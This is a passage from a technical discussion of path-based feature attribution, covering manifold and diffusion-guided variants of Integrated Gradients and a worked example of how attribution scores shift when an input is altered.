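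Other methods change the path and keep the baseline. In *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, Zaher et al. (2024) replace the straight line with a geodesic, the shortest route along the data surface, and report much greater robustness to targeted attacks. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes related work that uses diffusion models to keep the path near the training data.

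A path that ends at the altered input can still give different scores. Suppose the path to (1.5, 0.5, 1.5) goes straight from zero to (1, 1, 1) and then follows the kernel shift. The last part adds u ⊙ ∇F(x) = (1, −2, 1), so the scores become (2, 0, 2), a larger change than with the straight path. The scores would stay the same if the generative model mapped both inputs to the same point on the surface and the path ended there. But the explanation would then describe the reconstructed input, as it does with projection.
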